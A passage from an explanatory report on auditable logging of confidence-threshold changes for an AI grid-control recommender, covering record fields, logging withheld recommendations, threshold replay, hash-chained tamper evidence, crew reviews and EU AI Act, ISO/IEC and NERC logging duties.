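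| Which software was running? | Versions of the recommender, the scoring method and the network model |

The record should include the policy version because a threshold of 0.80 may be approved this winter but not next. For software that answers yes, no or "to be decided", *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes keeping the thresholds and fallback rules outside the model in a numbered policy. Each decision record contains the model version, the policy version, the probability of every answer and the final result, so a reviewer can tell whether a different answer came from a new model or a new policy.

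Information that the software doesn't record often can't be recovered later. Chandrasekaran's final data files had no column for the source of each example, so the paper cannot give an exact breakdown by source. The paper also gives two calibration errors for the same model on the same validation data, 0.034 and 0.041, calculated by separate procedures. A control room that stores calibration errors should also store the version of the calculation that produced each one.

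The clocks need to agree because the order of events can change the investigator's conclusion. If the display's clock is ten seconds slow, a recommendation that appeared just after the threshold fell will seem to have appeared just before, which would look like a software fault or an attack. The draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), recommends that log entries follow the order of events where feasible, and requires the system's documentation to justify the accuracy of its timestamps.

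### A night-shift change

In the invented control room, the night operator took over at 22:00 and kept the evening operator's threshold of 0.90, chosen because the wind forecast was poor. At 02:14, the night operator lowered it to 0.80:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 1482 |
| Time | 14 January 2026, 02:14:07 UTC |
| Desk | North |
| Threshold | 0.90 to 0.80 |
| Permitted range | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 (policy version 14) |
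| Operating mode | Normal, selected by the automatic trigger |
| Person and role | Operator 27, qualified for the north desk |
| Approver | None needed within the range |
| Reason | Forecast quality: "new wind forecast loaded at 01:50" |
| Expiry | Handover at 06:00; 0.85 applies from 06:10 unless the next operator keeps 0.80 |
| Software | Recommender 3.2, scoring method 3.2, network model of 12 January |
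| Network state | One line out for repair; 103% loading forecast on another for 05:00; full snapshot stored |
| Measurements | All current |
| Display before | Recommendation 20417 (score 0.83) and 20418 (score 0.76) withheld |
| Display after | 20417 shown, 20418 still withheld |

The operator enters only the new threshold and the reason, choosing a category from a short list and adding a few words if necessary. The software fills in the rest, so completing the record takes the operator a few seconds.

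The other fields help an investigator check the explanation the operator gives in the reason field. A better forecast is a good reason to change the threshold from 0.90. But the screen showed recommendation 20417 as withheld when the operator made the change, and the operator may just have wanted to see it. The investigator could compare the two forecasts and check how long the operator kept the new setting.

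The software also needs to record changes that no operator chose, such as a return to the default or an automatic switch to storm mode. It should record rejected requests too, because several attempts to set 0.70 in one week could point to an intruder, or to operators who find the permitted range too narrow.

### Why withheld recommendations belong in the log

A second log should contain every recommendation, displayed or not, with its score, the threshold in force, the proposed action and what the operator did. Suppose a control room keeps its threshold at 0.90 for 90 days, during which 900 situations arise. If results match the original replay, operators see 405 recommendations and the software withholds 495. A log of only the displayed recommendations would omit those 495. With the full log, engineers can simulate them and find that about 409 were sound and 86 unsafe.

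If the log left out the recommendations withheld at a threshold of 0.90, engineers could still calculate what a threshold of 0.95 would have shown, because operators would have seen all of those recommendations at 0.90. They could not do this for 0.80, because the recommendations scored between 0.80 and 0.90 would be missing. The log would therefore contain evidence for raising the threshold but none for lowering it, which is the same bias that operators get from experience.

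The log should also give the cause of each abstention. In Ortiz's video tests, the software abstained if it could not read the model's output, if the answer or confidence value was missing, or if the confidence was below the threshold. The model could also mark its own answer as an abstention, which Ortiz logged but did not use to decide the result. If a control room's log said only "withheld", engineers might mistake a formatting fault for low confidence and lower the threshold.

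To simulate a withheld recommendation later, engineers need the network data from that moment. Ortiz saved the exact time and a digital fingerprint of every video frame, so that each run used identical images. The equivalent on the grid is a stored snapshot of measurements, switch positions and forecasts. It should also record any gaps in the data, because the confidence score may not reflect them.

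### Replaying the log under another threshold

To replay the log, engineers keep the recorded scores and apply a different threshold to them. For the 90 days at 0.90, the results would be roughly:

| Threshold | Shown | Unsafe shown | Sound suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (in use) | 405 | 4 | 409 |
| 0.80 (replayed) | 585 | 12 | 237 |

The lower threshold would have shown another 172 sound recommendations and 8 unsafe ones. Comparing the same situations at both settings is fairer than comparing shifts that used 0.80 with shifts that used 0.90, because operators may choose 0.90 mainly on windy nights, when more recommendations are unsafe at any setting.

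Chandrasekaran demonstrates the method on 44,597 pairs of sentences, asking a model whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or left the matter open. The model scored 0.825 with every answer counted, on a measure that averages performance over the three possible answers. Removing the least confident tenth raised the score on the rest to 0.863 without retraining. But nobody acted on these answers, and a sentence pair stays the same whether the software answers or abstains, whereas the state of a power grid depends on which it does.

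Suppose the night operator had left the threshold at 0.90, never seen the coupler move and ordered redispatch instead. The redispatch could have pushed more power through a southern line, and the recommendations for the rest of the night would then have been about that line. A replay at 0.80 would include those recommendations, although the southern problem might never have arisen if the operator had opened the coupler at 02:15. The replay is most reliable for the first recommendation about each problem. For later ones, engineers would have to simulate the night again from the point where the operator might have acted differently, and guess what the operator would have done.

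Unsolved problems can also inflate the count of suppressed recommendations. If the recommender checks the network every five minutes and keeps withholding the same remedy for two hours, the log will contain 24 entries for one lost opportunity. If all 24 entries share a problem number, engineers can count them as one.

The replay also can't show how many unsafe recommendations operators would have carried out, because they may check recommendations more or less carefully at a different threshold. A replay can therefore help identify which settings to test with operators in a simulator, and it can reveal that the score has stopped working, but it can't show which threshold leads to the best decisions.

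### Making alterations visible

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has edited the records. With *append-only* storage, the software can add records but cannot change or delete them. If the night operator picked the wrong reason, the correction is a new record that refers to the original, number 1482.

An administrator with full control of the computer may still be able to bypass that restriction. *Hash chaining* makes such tampering visible. A hash is a short code computed from the contents of a record. Each record includes the previous record's hash, and the software computes the new record's hash from both its contents and that previous hash.

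A toy version shows the principle. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 37, add the new threshold in hundredths, and keep the last three digits. Starting from 001, the night produces three records:

| Record | Event | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1481 | 22:03, operator keeps 0.90 | 37 × 1 + 90 = 127 | 127 |
| 1482 | 02:14, operator sets 0.80 | 37 × 127 + 80 = 4,779 | 779 |
| 1483 | 06:10, default of 0.85 returns | 37 × 779 + 85 = 28,908 | 908 |

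Suppose someone later changes the threshold in record 1482 from 0.80 to 0.85. The calculation now gives 784, which doesn't match the stored 779. If they replace 779 with 784, the calculation for the next record gives 093 instead of 908. They have to recompute every later fingerprint to hide the change. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256 and include every field. Different contents with the same fingerprint are easy to find with the toy formula, but nobody knows a practical way to find them with SHA-256.

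A forger who controls the whole log can recompute the chain. To guard against this, the control room can send the latest fingerprint to someone outside it, for example to the safety authority every morning. If the authority holds 908 but the log now shows 093 for the same record, someone has altered the log. Records added since the last copy can still be altered without detection, so sending copies more often gives better protection.

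The chain of fingerprints can reveal that someone changed a record after the software wrote it, but not whether the record was true. If an operator gives a false reason or uses a colleague's account, the false entry still gets a valid fingerprint. Deleting old records needs planning because it removes the start of the chain. Engineers can keep the fingerprint of the last deleted record as the starting point for the remaining ones. If the chain uses a code such as "operator 27" and a separate file holds the name, the organisation can delete the name without changing the chain.

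### When logging fails

The ISO/IEC draft requires documentation to specify how the AI system handles logging failures, such as a full log memory, but lets the designer choose the response. Stopping the recommender as soon as logging fails would keep the log complete, but operators could then lose its help during an emergency because of a full disk. Continuing as normal would let people change the threshold without any record of the change.

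As a middle course, the program that enforces the permitted range could write each change to storage before applying it, so that no operator's change takes effect without a record. If the connection to the central log fails, the program would write to its own disk and copy the records across later. If that disk fails too, the program would refuse further threshold changes by operators. Operators could still switch the recommender off, and the automatic trigger could still start storm mode, because these actions are too important to delay. Each would need a handwritten entry.

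With ten situations a day, a one-hour logging failure would lose the details of less than one situation on average, so the recommender can reasonably stay on through a short outage. If the fault lasts beyond the end of the shift, the organisation should take the recommender offline. The logging program should also write a short entry every five minutes so that an investigator can tell a quiet night from a logging failure.

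### What to review each month

Single records help after an incident, while totals can reveal a badly chosen default or range before one. Four measures are easy to calculate: operators' changes per shift, the share of time at each end of the range, the number of reversals, and the differences between crews. A reversal here is a change that undoes the previous one within two hours. In four invented weeks, three crews each work 28 shifts:

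| Crew | Changes per shift | Time at 0.80 | Time at 0.90 | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10% | 15% | 2 |
| B | 0.7 | 5% | 70% | 1 |
| C | 2.0 | 40% | 20% | 18 |

Crew B may have lost confidence in the recommender, or it may have worked most of the windy nights. Before drawing conclusions, reviewers should compare crews under the same operating mode and at similar times of day, and work out whether the difference matters. With a *C* of 25, using 0.90 instead of 0.85 adds 18 units of cost per 2,000 situations, or €36,000 over 200 days. Crew B handles a third of the situations and spends 70 percent of its time at 0.90, so its preference adds about €8,400 in that period. That is enough reason to ask the crew why it prefers 0.90, but hardly enough to introduce a new rule.

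Crew C's reversals are more worrying. If most of its reductions came within minutes of an abstention, the crew is probably lowering the threshold to see individual recommendations and then raising it again. Nobody approved the range for that use. A longer minimum period at each setting or a better explanation in the abstention message might help.

Reviewers should not rank crews by the number of unsafe recommendations they saw. At a threshold of 0.85, each crew would see about 0.75 on average in four weeks, so the difference between a crew that saw none and a crew that saw two is mostly luck.

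### When operators fear the log

Naming the operator in the record can discourage changes that the operator has good reason to make. If the night operator lowers the threshold to 0.80 and then carries out an unsafe recommendation, record 1482 links that operator to the mistake, but there is no change record if the operator leaves the threshold at 0.90 and the software suppresses a sound remedy. An operator who expects blame is therefore safer leaving the threshold alone, even when 0.80 is the better choice. Participants in the experiments on threshold setting faced no disciplinary consequences, so those results cannot be used to estimate how strong this effect would be.

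Reviewers can correct part of the imbalance by examining decisions to keep a setting as well as decisions to change it, and by counting the sound recommendations that were hidden as well as the unsafe ones that were shown. They should judge each choice by what the operator could see at the time, which the display fields help to show. Choosing a threshold of 0.80 with a fresh forecast and three hours to spare was reasonable even if the next recommendation turned out to be one of the few unsafe ones.

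The record should still include names. A supervisor can't retrain an operator who keeps misunderstanding the control without knowing who it is, and an investigator may need to establish whether someone used a stolen account. The better compromise is to use crew totals for the monthly review and open the file of names only for a stated purpose, with a record of who opened it. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German organisation that sells consulting on the subject, the draft logging standard includes user IDs where privacy permits. A governance scheme determines who can read, write or delete the logs.

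European employers will also have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. That would be a good time to agree on how managers may use the log.

### Legal duties and standards

If the recommender counts as high-risk, *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires it to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the user organisation's own monitoring. The article sets minimum fields only for certain biometric identification systems. It doesn't mention thresholds or withheld recommendations, though it would be difficult to monitor a recommender's operation without logging them.

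Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on the organisation using the system. If the vendor stores the logs on its own servers, the control room's contract should guarantee it a full copy. Articles 12 and 19 apply from the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules.

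A six-month log is too short for this purpose. The control room needs 200 days to collect enough situations for a new replay. If a temporary change stays in place for 30 months, as one did at Guam, the log will no longer contain the original entry.

The November 2025 draft of the logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, lists the usual parts of an entry as the time, source, event type, data and severity, and gives a user override as an example of an event type. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the text had reached the final-draft stage. A European companion, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment in May and is planned for publication in May 2027. European harmonised standards can give a company that follows them a presumption of conformity with the Act, so a buyer can ask vendors now how they plan to meet both standards.

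Grid companies in North America have their own rule on configuration changes, set by the reliability organisation NERC. Version 5 of CIP-010, *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments*, requires companies to authorise changes that alter cyber security controls on the systems it covers, and to verify afterwards that those controls still work. For the systems with the highest impact, companies must also test most such changes beforehand and check for unauthorised ones at least every 35 days. A separate implementation plan sets the effective date, so companies have to check which version currently applies to them.

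This rule probably would not apply if an operator lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, because a confidence threshold is not a cyber security control. But on a covered system, the rule could apply to a software update of the recommender and to a change in how the system logs security events. NERC also requires companies to keep evidence of compliance for three calendar years. That would be a sensible minimum for threshold records too, since it would have covered the whole 30 months at Guam.
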